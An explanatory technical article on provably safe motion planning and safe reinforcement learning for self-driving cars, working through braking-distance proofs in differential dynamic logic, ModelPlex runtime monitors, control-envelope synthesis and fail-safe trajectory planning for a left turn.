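# Safe planning and safe reinforcement learning for local driving manoeuvres

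## Local driving objectives and two ways to reach them

Motion planning software works out how a self-driving car should move over the next few seconds. Each plan is meant to achieve a local objective, a short-range goal such as staying in lane, changing lanes or turning left that forms one step of a longer route. The car has to reach that goal without breaking a safety constraint, such as never hitting another vehicle. Engineers can have the car compute its motion as it drives, or they can train a policy beforehand. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that maps the current state to an action. With either method, engineers can try to prove mathematically that the car will execute only safe motions. The value of such a proof depends on how it defines "safe" and how well its model of cars and traffic matches real traffic.

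### The software around a left turn

*Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) divides driving decisions into four layers, which can be illustrated by a car turning left across oncoming traffic at a junction. The route planner uses a map of the road network to pick way-points for the whole journey, one of which lies to the left of the junction. The behavioural layer selects a manoeuvre from a finite set, usually with a finite-state machine (a list of driving modes with rules for switching between them). Here it switches from following the lane to crossing the junction. The motion planner designs a trajectory, meaning the positions, headings and speeds that the car should pass through over a short horizon. Low-level feedback control then adjusts the steering, throttle and brakes to keep the car close to that trajectory.

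Route planning hardly depends on what other drivers do from moment to moment. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) describes it as a static problem with mature commercial solutions. The motion planner works over much shorter distances. In the architecture that *Self-Driving Cars* (2019) describes, it receives a goal position, heading and speed for about five seconds ahead, which is fifty metres at 10 metres per second. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) also distinguishes the two by purpose, with route planning setting long-term objectives and motion planning generating paths "to achieve local objectives".

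Many newer cars no longer have these layers as separate programs. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) trace the industry's move to end-to-end networks, which developers train on fleet data to turn sensor input directly into driving actions. Tesla did so in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. The terms for the layers are still in use. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides planning into path, behaviour and motion planning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that end-to-end systems have a learned internal structure and that many of them output a trajectory or motion plan. This output matters for safety proofs because a separate component can check it before the car executes it, whatever system produced it.

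### The 2018 distinction

In *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), Fulton and Platzer set out how formal proof could extend to the motion-planning layer. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines in which software controls physical motion.) They described this layer as taking a local goal, such as a left turn, and producing commands for the low-level controller. They wrote that one can make it verifiably safe through "either safe planning or safe reinforcement learning". Both methods are meant to achieve the local objective without violating the system's safety constraints.

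The paper mentions safe planning but does not discuss it further. The four subsections that follow all concern learning and lead up to Justified Speculative Control, an algorithm that restricts a learning agent to actions proven safe for as long as the verified model fits the sensor observations.

### Planning

A planner uses a model to search through, or optimise over, the motions the car could make next. Hu, Chang and Wang give the usual form of the problem:

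$$\text{minimise} \quad c_{\text{end}}(x_H) + \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} c(x_k,u_k) \quad \text{so that} \quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k) \;\text{ and }\; x_k \in \Omega_{free} \;\text{ at every step}$$

Here $x_k$ is the car's state at step $k$ (position, heading, speed), $u_k$ is the control input (acceleration and steering), $H$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and $f$ is the model of how the car responds. The cost $c$ measures what the designers want to avoid at each step, such as delay or harsh braking, and $c_{\text{end}}$ does the same for the plan's final state. $\Omega_{free}$ is the set of collision-free states, and further constraints keep the states and inputs within physical limits. The solver may trade delay against comfort, but it may not leave $\Omega_{free}$ to improve either. The car executes the first part of the solution, measures its state again, and solves a new problem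 at the next control cycle.

A planner that satisfies this safety constraint can still cause a collision, because $\Omega_{free}$ depends on a prediction of where other road users will be. Suppose an oncoming car is 60 metres from the point where the two paths cross, driving at 15 metres per second, and the left turn takes 3.5 seconds to complete. At constant speed the oncoming car arrives after 4 seconds, so the planner finds a valid trajectory with half a second to spare. If the other driver accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the car arrives after about 3.3 seconds, while the turning car is still in the way. Replanning helps only while the turning car can still stop before the crossing point or get clear of it. Safe planning, in the strict sense, means that the car executes only trajectories it has verified against every motion the model allows the other driver, including unlikely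 ones.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning an agent improves its behaviour by acting and observing the results. Fulton and Platzer define the problem by four things: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition, and a function that gives the state which follows an action. In the usual version, which Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also adopt, the transition is random with fixed probabilities, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected total

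$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

For the left turn, the state could include the distance and speed of the oncoming car, and the actions could be to wait, creep forward or go. The reward could be positive for clearing the junction, slightly negative for every second of waiting and strongly negative for a collision.

The agent usually starts without knowing the transition probabilities, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it can't yet predict. An ordinary agent explores more or less at random and, as Krasowski and colleagues note, takes bad actions many times before it learns to avoid them. For example, an agent with no restrictions learns that a three-second gap is too short by repeatedly pulling out into gaps of that length.

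The two methods differ most in practice in when they do their computing and when they can cause harm. A planner does its heavy computing in the car, within each control cycle and on limited hardware, and it can cause harm only when the car executes a bad plan or when no good plan is ready in time. A learner does most of its computing beforehand, and the trained network then needs very little time to produce an action, but the learner can cause harm both during training and after deployment. Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, the slides for the 2018 talk, called a run-time safety monitor useful during training and "crucial after deployment".

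Developers can take most of the danger out of training by moving it into a simulator. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-stage method, in which a network first imitates good human drivers and then improves by reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous scenes, many of them synthetic. Deployment still carries risk, because a policy that drives perfectly in simulation can fail on the road, where sensor noise, vehicle dynamics and other people's behaviour all differ somewhat from the simulator's.

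### Safety and liveness

Safety means that something bad never happens, and liveness means that the system eventually reaches its goal, or always still can. A parked car with its motor off is safe because it will not run into anyone, but it lacks liveness because it will not get anywhere. The same is true of a car that waits at a junction for ever because no gap ever looks large enough.

Fulton and Platzer work in a logic that can express both kinds of statement. If $\alpha$ is a program describing the controller and the physics of the car, then $[\alpha]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds after every possible run of $\alpha$, and $\langle\alpha\rangle\varphi$ means that it holds after at least one. "No collision" should hold after every run, so it is written with square brackets. "The car has cleared the junction" can be written with angle brackets, but this claim is rather weak, because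 a single run in which the oncoming driver happens to brake is enough to make it true. Guaranteeing that the car will complete its turn whatever other drivers do is far harder, and is impossible against an endless stream of traffic.

The main worked example in their paper is the safety property that a car on a straight road stays short of a fixed obstacle. A controller that brakes in every cycle satisfies it. Platzer's slides list this as a drawback of verified control, which establishes "what is safe" but not "what is useful". Reinforcement learning is supposed to choose useful actions from among the safe ones, but Krasowski and colleagues mention agents that learn to act safely and ignore the task. A proof of the safety property would not reveal this, so a claim that a car completes its turns needs separate evidence.

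Even the safety half depends on how the constraint is defined. According to Krasowski and colleagues, researchers often weaken it in practice to "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count unavoidable collisions caused by other road users as violations. A "provably safe" car can therefore still be in a crash. This weaker constraint is reasonable because no controller can prevent another driver from deliberately hitting a stationary car.

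### Three strengths of claim

Researchers use "safe" for claims of very different strength. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) sorts these claims into three levels, according to whether a method encourages the system to respect its constraints, makes it likely to do so, or guarantees that it will.

The weakest claim rests on a penalty in the reward. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for waiting for the next gap and 1,000 for a collision, and the next gap is certain to be safe. The best policy then takes any gap with a collision risk below one in a thousand. A penalty of a million lowers that threshold to one in a million, and no finite penalty lowers it to zero. Even this assumes that the agent estimates the risks correctly, which it will not do early in training or in situations unlike those it trained on. A more careful variant leaves the reward unchanged and limits expected violations. Hu,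 Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, object that unsafe states remain too probable for driving under such limits. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, still report near-zero violations in extensive simulations of multi-lane traffic, but those results do not limit what the policy may do in the next scene.

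A probabilistic bound limits the chance of a violation to at most some number $\delta$, provided the probability model is right. Such bounds suit cases where nobody can put a firm maximum on measurement errors or disturbances. However, small risks add up over a fleet's many turns. If $\delta$ is one in 10,000 per turn and the true risk equals $\delta$, the probability of at least one violation in 10,000 independent turns is about 63 percent.

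The strongest claim is a hard guarantee, relative to a model, that the constraint holds at every moment for every disturbance within the model's bounds. Krasowski and colleagues explain that the model may be simpler than reality but must cover everything the real system could do that affects safety. Where no such model exists, the method does not apply. A sound check against such a model never approves an unsafe action, but it can reject safe ones.

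For collisions, *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints because a single violation is catastrophic. It considers soft constraints appropriate for exploration in simulation and for expressing preferences. It advises using both, with penalties to shape training and a hard filter at execution. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) describes a similar division. A learned policy outputs "Desires", which the system converts into a cost function, and a planner with no learned parts searches for the lowest-cost trajectory that satisfies the hard constraints.

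### Why a proof covers unlikely disturbances too

Reinforcement learning averages over outcomes, weighting each by its probability, whereas a hard guarantee must hold regardless of those probabilities. Fulton and Platzer argue that a safety analysis must include a disturbance even if it occurs only 5 percent of the time, because it may well occur at some point in a long drive. If the disturbance has an independent 5 percent chance of occurring in each control cycle, it is more likely than not to occur within 14 cycles, which is under a second and a half at ten cycles a second. Treating every disturbance as possible also means the engineer does not need to know the probabilities, which are hard to obtain for the behaviour of other road users at a junction.

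Planning for every possible disturbance makes the car wait longer to turn left, because it needs a larger gap. If the planner assumes that the oncoming car keeps to 15 metres per second, a 3.5-second turn needs a gap of a little over 52 metres. If it has to allow for any acceleration up to 2 metres per second squared, the gap grows to about 65 metres. With no upper limit on acceleration, no gap would be enough. "Every possible disturbance" therefore means every disturbance that the model permits, and the proof does not cover a driver who accelerates at 3 metres per second squared.

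Road testing alone cannot replace this kind of argument for the rarest and worst outcomes. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its fatality rate is no worse than that of human drivers. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than its human benchmark, but too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatalities alone. Those miles also pool many software releases. A proof covers all runs of the model before the car first drives, and engineers then need road miles to find out where the model differs from real driving.

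## From a braking-distance proof to a set of permitted actions

Fulton and Platzer begin with a car that must stay short of a fixed obstacle on a straight road. This is easier than a left turn across traffic, where the outcome depends on what another driver does. The proof extends ordinary braking-distance arithmetic to every disturbance the model allows. It also covers every controller that passes a few tests, so engineers can use it with a planner or a neural network that they could not verify directly.

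### The car as a program

The car is at position $p$ with speed $v$, and the obstacle is at $o$. At least once every $T$ seconds, the controller chooses between accelerating at $A$ and braking at $B$. A disturbance $d$, such as a slope or a gust, adds to the car's acceleration. Nobody knows $d$ in advance, but the model assumes it lies between $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$, and $d_{\max}$ is assumed to be smaller than $B$, so the brakes can always slow the car.

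Fulton and Platzer write this as a hybrid program, which mixes ordinary program steps (the computer's decisions) with differential equations (the car's motion):

$$\bigl((\textit{accel}\cup\textit{brake});\ \textit{disturb};\ \textit{move}\bigr)^*$$

| Part | Program | In words |
|---|---|---|
| *accel* | $?G;\ a:=A$ | Check that the condition $G$ holds, then accelerate |
| *brake* | $a:=-B$ | Brake, with no condition |
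| *disturb* | $d:=*;\ ?(d_{\min}\le d\le d_{\max})$ | Let the disturbance take any value within its bounds |
| *move* | $t:=0;\ \{p'=v,\ v'=a+d,\ t'=1\ \&\ v\ge 0\wedge t\le T\}$ | Drive for any time up to $T$, never backwards |

A semicolon means "then", $\cup$ means "either one", and the star at the end means "repeat any number of times". A question mark is a test, and a run that fails a test is discarded. The assignment $d:=*$ picks any real number. Here, as in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025), which uses the same language, every such assignment comes with a test that narrows the choice. None of these choices has a probability, so the proof has to cover every combination of actions and disturbances.

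### What the formula claims

The square brackets in the previous section belong to differential dynamic logic, a logic for stating and proving claims about hybrid programs. The claim about the car is

$$A>0\ \wedge\ B>0\ \wedge\ d_{\min}\le d\le d_{\max}<B\ \wedge\ o-p>\frac{v^2}{2(B-d_{\max})}\ \rightarrow\ [\textit{program}]\ p<o .$$

In words, if the engine and brakes work, the disturbance stays within bounds that the brakes can overcome, and the car starts with more than its stopping distance in front of it, then the car will still be short of the obstacle after any number of control cycles, whichever permitted action the controller takes in each and whatever the disturbance does within its bounds. Because *move* may end at any instant up to $T$, "after every run" covers every moment during a cycle as well as its end. The guarantee also has no time limit, which *Verification of Autonomous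 Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) counts as a major advantage over many methods that compute reachable sets.

The brackets cover only runs that pass their tests, so the formula can be true even when the controller has no permitted action. If an engineer deleted *brake* from the program, no run could continue once the car was too close to the obstacle to accelerate. The formula would still be true, but a real car would keep moving and hit the obstacle. A useful model therefore also needs a guarantee that at least one action always passes its test. Here *brake* has no test, so the controller always has an available action.

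### Why accelerating needs more room than braking

The safety condition $p<o$ is too weak to carry the proof. A car one metre from the obstacle at 20 metres per second satisfies it and is about to crash. The proof needs an invariant, a condition that stays true after every control cycle once it is true:

$$o-p>\frac{v^2}{2(B-d_{\max})}$$

The right-hand side is the distance the car needs to stop under full braking with the maximum forward disturbance. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, require three things of an invariant: it holds at the start, each cycle preserves it, and it implies safety. The formula assumes that the invariant holds at the start. The invariant implies safety because a stopping distance is never negative, so $o-p$ must be positive. The hard part is showing that each cycle preserves it.

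While the car brakes, the gap to the obstacle shrinks at $v$ metres per second. The stopping distance shrinks at $v(B-d)/(B-d_{\max})$ metres per second, which is at least $v$ because $d$ is at most $d_{\max}$. The car's spare distance therefore never falls. For example, with $B=5$ and $d_{\max}=1$, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop, so if it is 52 metres from the obstacle, it has 2 metres to spare. After half a second of braking against the worst disturbance, it has covered 9.5 metres and slowed to 18 metres per second. It has 42.5 metres left and needs 40.5 to stop, so it still has 2 metres to spare.

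When the car accelerates, the gap shrinks and the stopping distance grows. Checking the invariant at the moment of decision is then not enough, because the controller may not get another chance to brake for $T$ seconds. The condition $G$ looks one full cycle ahead:

$$o-\left(p+vT+\frac{(A+d_{\max})T^2}{2}\right)>\frac{\bigl(v+(A+d_{\max})T\bigr)^2}{2(B-d_{\max})}$$

On the left is the gap that will remain after $T$ seconds, and on the right is the stopping distance from the higher speed. (Fulton and Platzer's Example 1 leaves out $o$, apparently by mistake. The monitor later in the same paper includes it.)

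Their model has only the two actions. Coasting is an obvious third, and the same condition covers it with $A$ set to zero. For $v=20$ metres per second, $B=5$ and $A=2$ metres per second squared, and $T=0.5$ seconds, the car must have more than the following distance to the obstacle:

| Action | No disturbance | $d_{\max}=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 40 m | 50 m |
| Coast | 50 m | 62.7 m |
| Accelerate | 54.35 m | 68.2 m |

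A car 52 metres from the obstacle may brake or coast if there is no disturbance, but may only brake if the disturbance can reach 1 metre per second squared. If it coasts anyway and the disturbance stays at its maximum, half a second later it has 41.9 metres left and needs 52.5 to stop. Even with the brakes fully on, it then hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second.

### Checking the proof by computer

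KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic. No algorithm can decide every formula in this logic, so the developer usually supplies the difficult ideas, especially the invariant, and guides the proof with a script. For the car, the prover can solve the equations of motion, which leaves a set of inequalities over the real numbers. A standard algorithm can decide these, but it becomes very slow as the formulas grow, which is one reason verified models tend to be simple.

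The proof doesn't assign numbers to the letters in the formula, so it holds for every car and road that meet the assumptions. On a wet road where $B$ is only 3, the same formula gives a braking distance of 100 metres from 20 metres per second, with no new proof. However, the car's software must use the new value of $B$. If it still uses 5, the proof remains correct, but its assumptions no longer match the road the car is on.

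Engineers also have to trust the prover. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) reduced the need for that trust by verifying KeYmaera X in a second theorem prover, Isabelle/HOL.

### The choice that remains

The program above describes a control envelope, which is the set of all actions proved safe in each state. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) points out that one such proof applies to many controllers built for different purposes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer) notes that the proof usually does not show which permitted action is the most efficient.

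The choice among permitted actions matters to passengers. A controller might hold 20 metres per second for as long as the envelope permits. With the disturbance bound, coasting fails its test between 53 and 63 metres from the obstacle, and the car must then brake at 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity. Stopping at a gentler 2 metres per second squared takes 100 metres, so a driver who wanted a gentle stop would start braking well before the envelope required it. The envelope permits both the late, hard stop and a stop half a kilometre from the obstacle. A planner's cost function or a learner's reward determines which permitted action the car takes, and engineers can adjust either one without changing the proof.

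A planner can use an action outside the table only with an envelope that includes it. Gentle braking, for example, is not among the table's three actions. With $A$ replaced by $-2$ for gentle braking, the one-cycle test requires 57.4 metres under the disturbance bound, provided the car does not stop within the cycle. Other models allow a range of actions. In a small example by Prebet and colleagues, the controller may set any velocity $v$ that satisfies $p+Tv>0$, which keeps the car's position positive until the next decision.

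### From the proof to two run-time tests

Everything so far concerns a model, but the car's controller may be a neural network that looks nothing like the program in the proof, and the road may not behave like the equations. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method turns the verified model into tests that the car can run as it drives.

They start with a question about two states, one before a step and one after it: could the model have got from the first to the second? In the logic this is a formula with angle brackets,

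$$\langle \textit{program}\rangle\,(p=p^+ \wedge v=v^+ \wedge a=a^+ \wedge \dots),$$

where the plus signs mark the later values. It is true if at least one run of the program connects the two states. The safety proof has already established that every run is safe. So if some run explains what happened, what happened was safe.

A car could not evaluate that formula directly, because it contains a loop, choices between actions and a differential equation. ModelPlex removes these beforehand, using the proof rules of the logic. It reduces the loop to a single pass, turns each choice into an "or", turns each test into a condition, and replaces the differential equation with its solution. The resulting formula contains only arithmetic, so the car can substitute measured values and get true or false in time proportional to the formula's length.

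Applied to the controller's part of the program, this produces a controller monitor, which tests whether a chosen action lies inside the envelope. For the car it is essentially

$$\bigl(a^+=A\ \wedge\ G\bigr)\ \vee\ \left(a^+=-B\ \wedge\ o-p>\frac{v^2}{2(B-d_{\max})}\right),$$

together with checks that the controller has not altered $p$, $v$ or $o$. If a network proposes to accelerate at 52 metres, $G$ fails because it requires 68.2, and the safety layer brakes instead.

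The braking half of this monitor includes the invariant, although *brake* had no test in the program. While the model holds, the invariant is always true, so the added test makes no difference. But under the disturbance bound, no action passes for a car that is 45 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second. Either the car started too close or something happened that the model did not allow. Braking hard is still the sensible response, although no proof covers it.

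The model monitor runs after the car has moved and tests whether the observed motion fits the model. Suppose the disturbance can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. After half a second of braking from 20 metres per second, the car should be doing between 17 and 18. If it is doing 18.6, the disturbance must have been 2.2, perhaps because of ice, and the monitor returns false. (What the car should do then is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

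The simple car model also has a defect that affects this monitor. When the car has stopped with its brakes on, the equation $v'=-B+d$ would make its speed negative, which the model does not allow. No time can therefore pass in the model while the car is in that state, so the monitor, taken literally, would raise an alarm about a stationary car. The two-car highway model of Prebet and colleagues deals with this by setting a car's acceleration to zero when it stops.

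Mitsch and Platzer use a controller monitor, which acts before a command reaches the brakes or engine. They reject monitoring the safety condition itself because once $p<o$ is false, the car has already hit the obstacle. Monitoring the invariant is also too late, since a car that has left it may no longer be able to stop. For models that leave out disturbances, they add a prediction monitor, which checks before each action whether a bounded deviation from the model could take the car outside the invariant by the next cycle.

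*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex monitors with Simplex, an older design that switches from an unverified controller to a trusted backup. The monitors do the same job, but they are proved correct and also check the model of the surroundings. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends them to systems whose sensors do not reveal the whole state. A correct formula does not guarantee correct machine code, so Bohrer and colleagues built a chain of proofs from the verified model to the executable program, which they tried on ordinary robotics hardware.

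### Why a monitor can reject a safe action

A monitor can return false for a safe action. The most common reason is the worst-case assumption. For example, at 52 metres with $d_{\max}=1$, the monitor rejects coasting. But if the air is still and the road is flat, the car could coast for half a second, brake, and stop 2 metres short of the obstacle.

Other false alarms come from the way ModelPlex builds the formula. Some of its proof steps work in only one direction, so the final arithmetic implies the original formula but is not equivalent to it. One such step reduces the loop to a single pass. If the car misses a reading and two cycles pass between checks, the motion may fit the model, but the monitor checks it against a single cycle and raises an alarm. Rounding makes the monitor slightly more conservative, because Mitsch and Platzer represent each number as a small interval containing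 its true value, and an inequality passes only if it holds at the unfavourable ends.

A monitor built from a model with no allowance for error would keep switching to the fallback, because real sensors never return exactly the position that an equation predicts. Mitsch and Platzer therefore put the expected sensor error and disturbance into the model before they prove anything. In the table of distances, allowing for a disturbance of 1 adds 10 metres to the distance for braking and almost 14 metres to the distance for accelerating.

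### Deriving the envelope automatically

For a car and a wall, school physics is enough to work out $G$. In harder problems, finding the right conditions is the main difficulty, and Kabra and colleagues remark that most first designs fail verification. The engineer gives their algorithm, CESAR, an incomplete model containing the possible actions, the equations of motion and the safety condition, and CESAR fills in the invariant and the test for each action.

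CESAR treats the problem as a game between the controller and its surroundings. The ideal invariant contains every state from which the controller could stay safe forever if it played perfectly, but an endless game is hard to solve directly. CESAR therefore starts with a game that is harder for the controller but easier to solve, in which the controller must use the same action forever. For a train that must stop before a point $e$, that action is braking, and the resulting invariant is $e-p>v^2/2B$. CESAR then permits an action whenever taking it for one control cycle is certain to preserve the invariant. For acceleration, this gives $e-p>vT+AT^2/2+(v+AT)^2/2B$, which is $G$ without the disturbance.

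One fallback action is sometimes not enough. Kabra and colleagues describe a robot in an L-shaped corridor that can move only left or down. In the upper arm, either direction leads to a wall if the robot keeps to it, but going left and then down is safe. CESAR finds this fallback by allowing a switch between actions. It also finds the condition for the fallback to work, which is that the robot must not travel further in one control cycle than the width of the opening, or it may miss the turn.

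CESAR solved eight test problems in 14 to 49 seconds each, and KeYmaera X confirmed every solution. Six of the solutions are provably optimal, meaning that no correct envelope could allow more actions. The approach assumes that the controller runs at least once every $T$ seconds, and it does not handle an opponent who makes decisions.

Traffic contains such opponents. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) moves to a logic in which angle brackets mean that the controller has a strategy that reaches the goal whatever its opponent does. The earlier liveness claim about the left turn was weaker, because a single lucky run could satisfy it. The paper's tool took 91 seconds to derive an envelope for following a car that may brake suddenly. It also handles problems in which the controller must reach a target as well as avoid danger, but not yet dependably.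 On 25 randomly generated obstacle courses for a quadcopter, it solved 17 and ran out of time on 8, while a specialised tool solved all 25. The specialised tool needs a number for every parameter, however, so it cannot produce one answer for all values of $A$, $B$ and $T$.

Language models have since taken over some of the expert's work. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, had GPT-5 propose proof scripts, which KeYmaera X checked. When a script failed, GPT-5 summarised what had gone wrong and tried again. This approach proved all five case studies for at most 24 dollars each, while KeYmaera X's own automation had proved none. One of the five, a reactor cooling system, had taken a human expert three days. The same approach derived envelopes for four of the five. A mistake by GPT-5 can waste time but cannot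 produce a false proof, because KeYmaera X checks the result. None of the case studies involves a car, though one involves a train with air brakes and realistic resistance. The engineer still has to write a model that fits the real system.

### From the straight road to driving software

The model of a car on a straight road does not include steering. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) applies the same method to robots that move in a plane. The strongest safety property it proves for moving obstacles requires the robot to stop before any collision and to leave the obstacle enough room to stop too.

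In October 2026, Ishii (2026) applied the method to Autoware, a full open-source driving system that developers use on real vehicles, in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*. The controller node receives a planned trajectory and computes the steering and acceleration to follow it, by default every 0.03 seconds. A direct model of the node contains sines and cosines, which make proofs in KeYmaera X difficult. Ishii removed them by describing each target point as seen from the car, and replaced the detailed control law with a free choice of curvature and acceleration within limits. KeYmaera X could then prove both safety and liveness for the simpler model.

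To test whether the real software fits that model, Ishii recorded Autoware driving a simulated route through Shinjuku in Tokyo and checked the recordings against the model's assumptions. The car reached its target points to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed. These checks ran after the drive, so they could not correct any action. "Safe" here means only that the car stays close to the trajectory it received. That trajectory could still lead into another vehicle, so collision avoidance depends on the planner.

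## Safe planning with a fail-safe trajectory always in reserve

Collision avoidance need not depend on the planner. Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe a safety layer that provides it for any planner, including a neural network. It sits between the planner and the controller and repeats the same steps in every planning cycle:

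1. The planner proposes an intended motion, usually several seconds long, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The safety layer computes every position that other road users could legally reach.
3. It finds the last moment on the intended motion at which the car could still escape, whatever they do. This is the time-to-react.
4. From that point it plans a fail-safe trajectory, an emergency motion ending in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely.
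5. The controller receives the intended motion up to the time-to-react, followed by the fail-safe trajectory.

If the layer can't complete these steps, the car keeps to the plan it verified in the previous cycle.

Engineers use KeYmaera X to prove a control envelope safe for all values of its parameters before the car drives. Pek and Althoff's car instead checks one trajectory against the traffic around it, several times a second. A short general proof, done once on paper, shows that these repeated checks keep the car safe for as long as it drives.

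### Every legal position of other traffic

The method guarantees legal safety, which *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) defines as never causing an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. For example, as long as the car stays in its lane, the fail-safe planner ignores vehicles behind it, because the rules require them to keep their distance. An emergency stop in front of a tailgater is therefore legally safe, although it may end in a collision.

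Set-based prediction computes where each road user could be at each future moment. It begins with all the positions and speeds that fit the sensor readings, including their errors, and works out the reachable set under every permitted combination of steering and acceleration. Adding the vehicle's length and width gives the area of road it might occupy. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, list four assumptions that keep this area small. Vehicles have a maximum acceleration, do not reverse in their lane, stop accelerating at a set speed, and change only into lanes that run in the same direction. If a driver breaks one of these assumptions, the software drops it for that driver alone. (A later section covers traffic that breaks the rules.)

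Even with these limits, the areas grow quickly. Suppose another car is driving at 10 metres per second, can brake or accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, and will not exceed 13.9 metres per second (about 50 km/h). After one second, its front bumper could be anywhere along a 5-metre stretch of road. After three seconds the stretch is 30 metres long, since the car may have stopped or sped up. The areas for a few such cars would soon cover every route through a junction, so Pek and Althoff don't try to verify the whole intended motion.

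The computing time also grows with the number of road users, and a busy junction can have more than a hundred. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, save time by starting with a crude model, in which a vehicle can change speed and direction instantly but cannot exceed a maximum speed, so the area it might reach is a circle. If the circle does not touch the car's planned path, no further work is necessary. Otherwise the software computes the area again with a more realistic model and keeps only the part that both models allow. Keeping only this part is sound because each model includes everything the real vehicle could do.

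### States in which the car can stay safe

A collision-free state is not necessarily a safe one, as the car one metre from an obstacle at 20 metres per second showed. Pek and Althoff write $\mathcal F(t)$ for the states that are collision-free at time $t$ against every legal position of other traffic. The invariably safe set is the part of $\mathcal F(t)$ from which the car can remain collision-free for ever:

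$$\mathcal S(t)=\{x\in\mathcal F(t)\;:\;\chi(t',x,\Phi)\in\mathcal F(t')\ \text{ for all } t'>t\}$$

Here $\chi(t',x,\Phi)$ is the state that the car reaches at time $t'$ if it starts in $x$ and follows the control law $\Phi$, such as "brake to a stop" or "follow the car in front at a safe distance". The set serves the same purpose as the stopping-distance invariant on the straight road, except that it moves with the traffic.

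Computing the whole set in real time would take too long, so the safety layer uses a smaller set that certainly lies inside it. A state qualifies if the car is far enough from the vehicle ahead either to brake behind it or to swerve into the next lane, even if that vehicle makes an emergency stop. The distance for braking is

$$\Delta_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{v_b^2}{2a_b}+v\,\delta ,$$

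where $v$ and $a$ are the car's speed and maximum braking, $v_b$ and $a_b$ are those of the vehicle ahead, and $\delta$ is the reaction time. The formula applies when the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the car. For swerving, the car must cover less distance while it moves sideways than the gap plus whatever the other vehicle travels as it brakes.

Pek and Althoff's road tests used braking of 4 metres per second squared, sideways acceleration of up to 8 metres per second squared, and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. With these limits, a car travelling at 13.9 metres per second needs 28.3 metres to stop behind a stationary obstacle, but only 17.2 metres to swerve into a lane 3.5 metres away. Below about 7.5 metres per second, braking needs less room than swerving. If the vehicle ahead is also moving at 13.9 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, a gap of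 9 metres is enough for braking.

A stationary car is not always in an invariably safe state. In the recorded left turn described below, for example, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) allows the fail-safe trajectory to end before or after the junction but never inside it.

### The time-to-react in a left turn

The time-to-react is the latest time at which the car, following its intended motion, is still in the invariably safe set:

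$$t_{\text{TTR}}=\sup\{t\;:\;\chi(t,x_0,u)\in\mathcal S(t)\}$$

where $x_0$ is the car's current state and $u$ is the intended sequence of steering and acceleration commands.

Suppose a car approaches a junction at a steady 8 metres per second to turn left. It is 15 metres from the conflict zone, where its path crosses the oncoming lane, and an oncoming car could legally reach that zone during the turn. The safety layer therefore can't verify the whole turn. The car can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs $8^2/(2\times4)=8$ metres to stop. It may continue for another 7 metres, or 0.875 seconds, before it must brake.

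A reaction time of 0.3 seconds would use up 2.4 of those metres and cut the time-to-react to 0.575 seconds. If the planned motion accelerates into the turn at 2 metres per second squared, the time-to-react falls to about 0.55 seconds even with no reaction time.

In practice the car rarely has to brake, because it checks the scene again before braking becomes necessary. Suppose the next check comes after 0.6 seconds. The car is now 10.2 metres from the conflict zone and can still stop with 2.2 metres to spare. If the oncoming car has passed, the layer can verify the turn and the car drives on without slowing down. Otherwise, the car begins to brake 0.275 seconds after the check. It keeps checking as it slows and can abandon the stop as soon as the turn passes verification. After one second of braking, it is 2 metres from the zone and moving at 4 metres per second.

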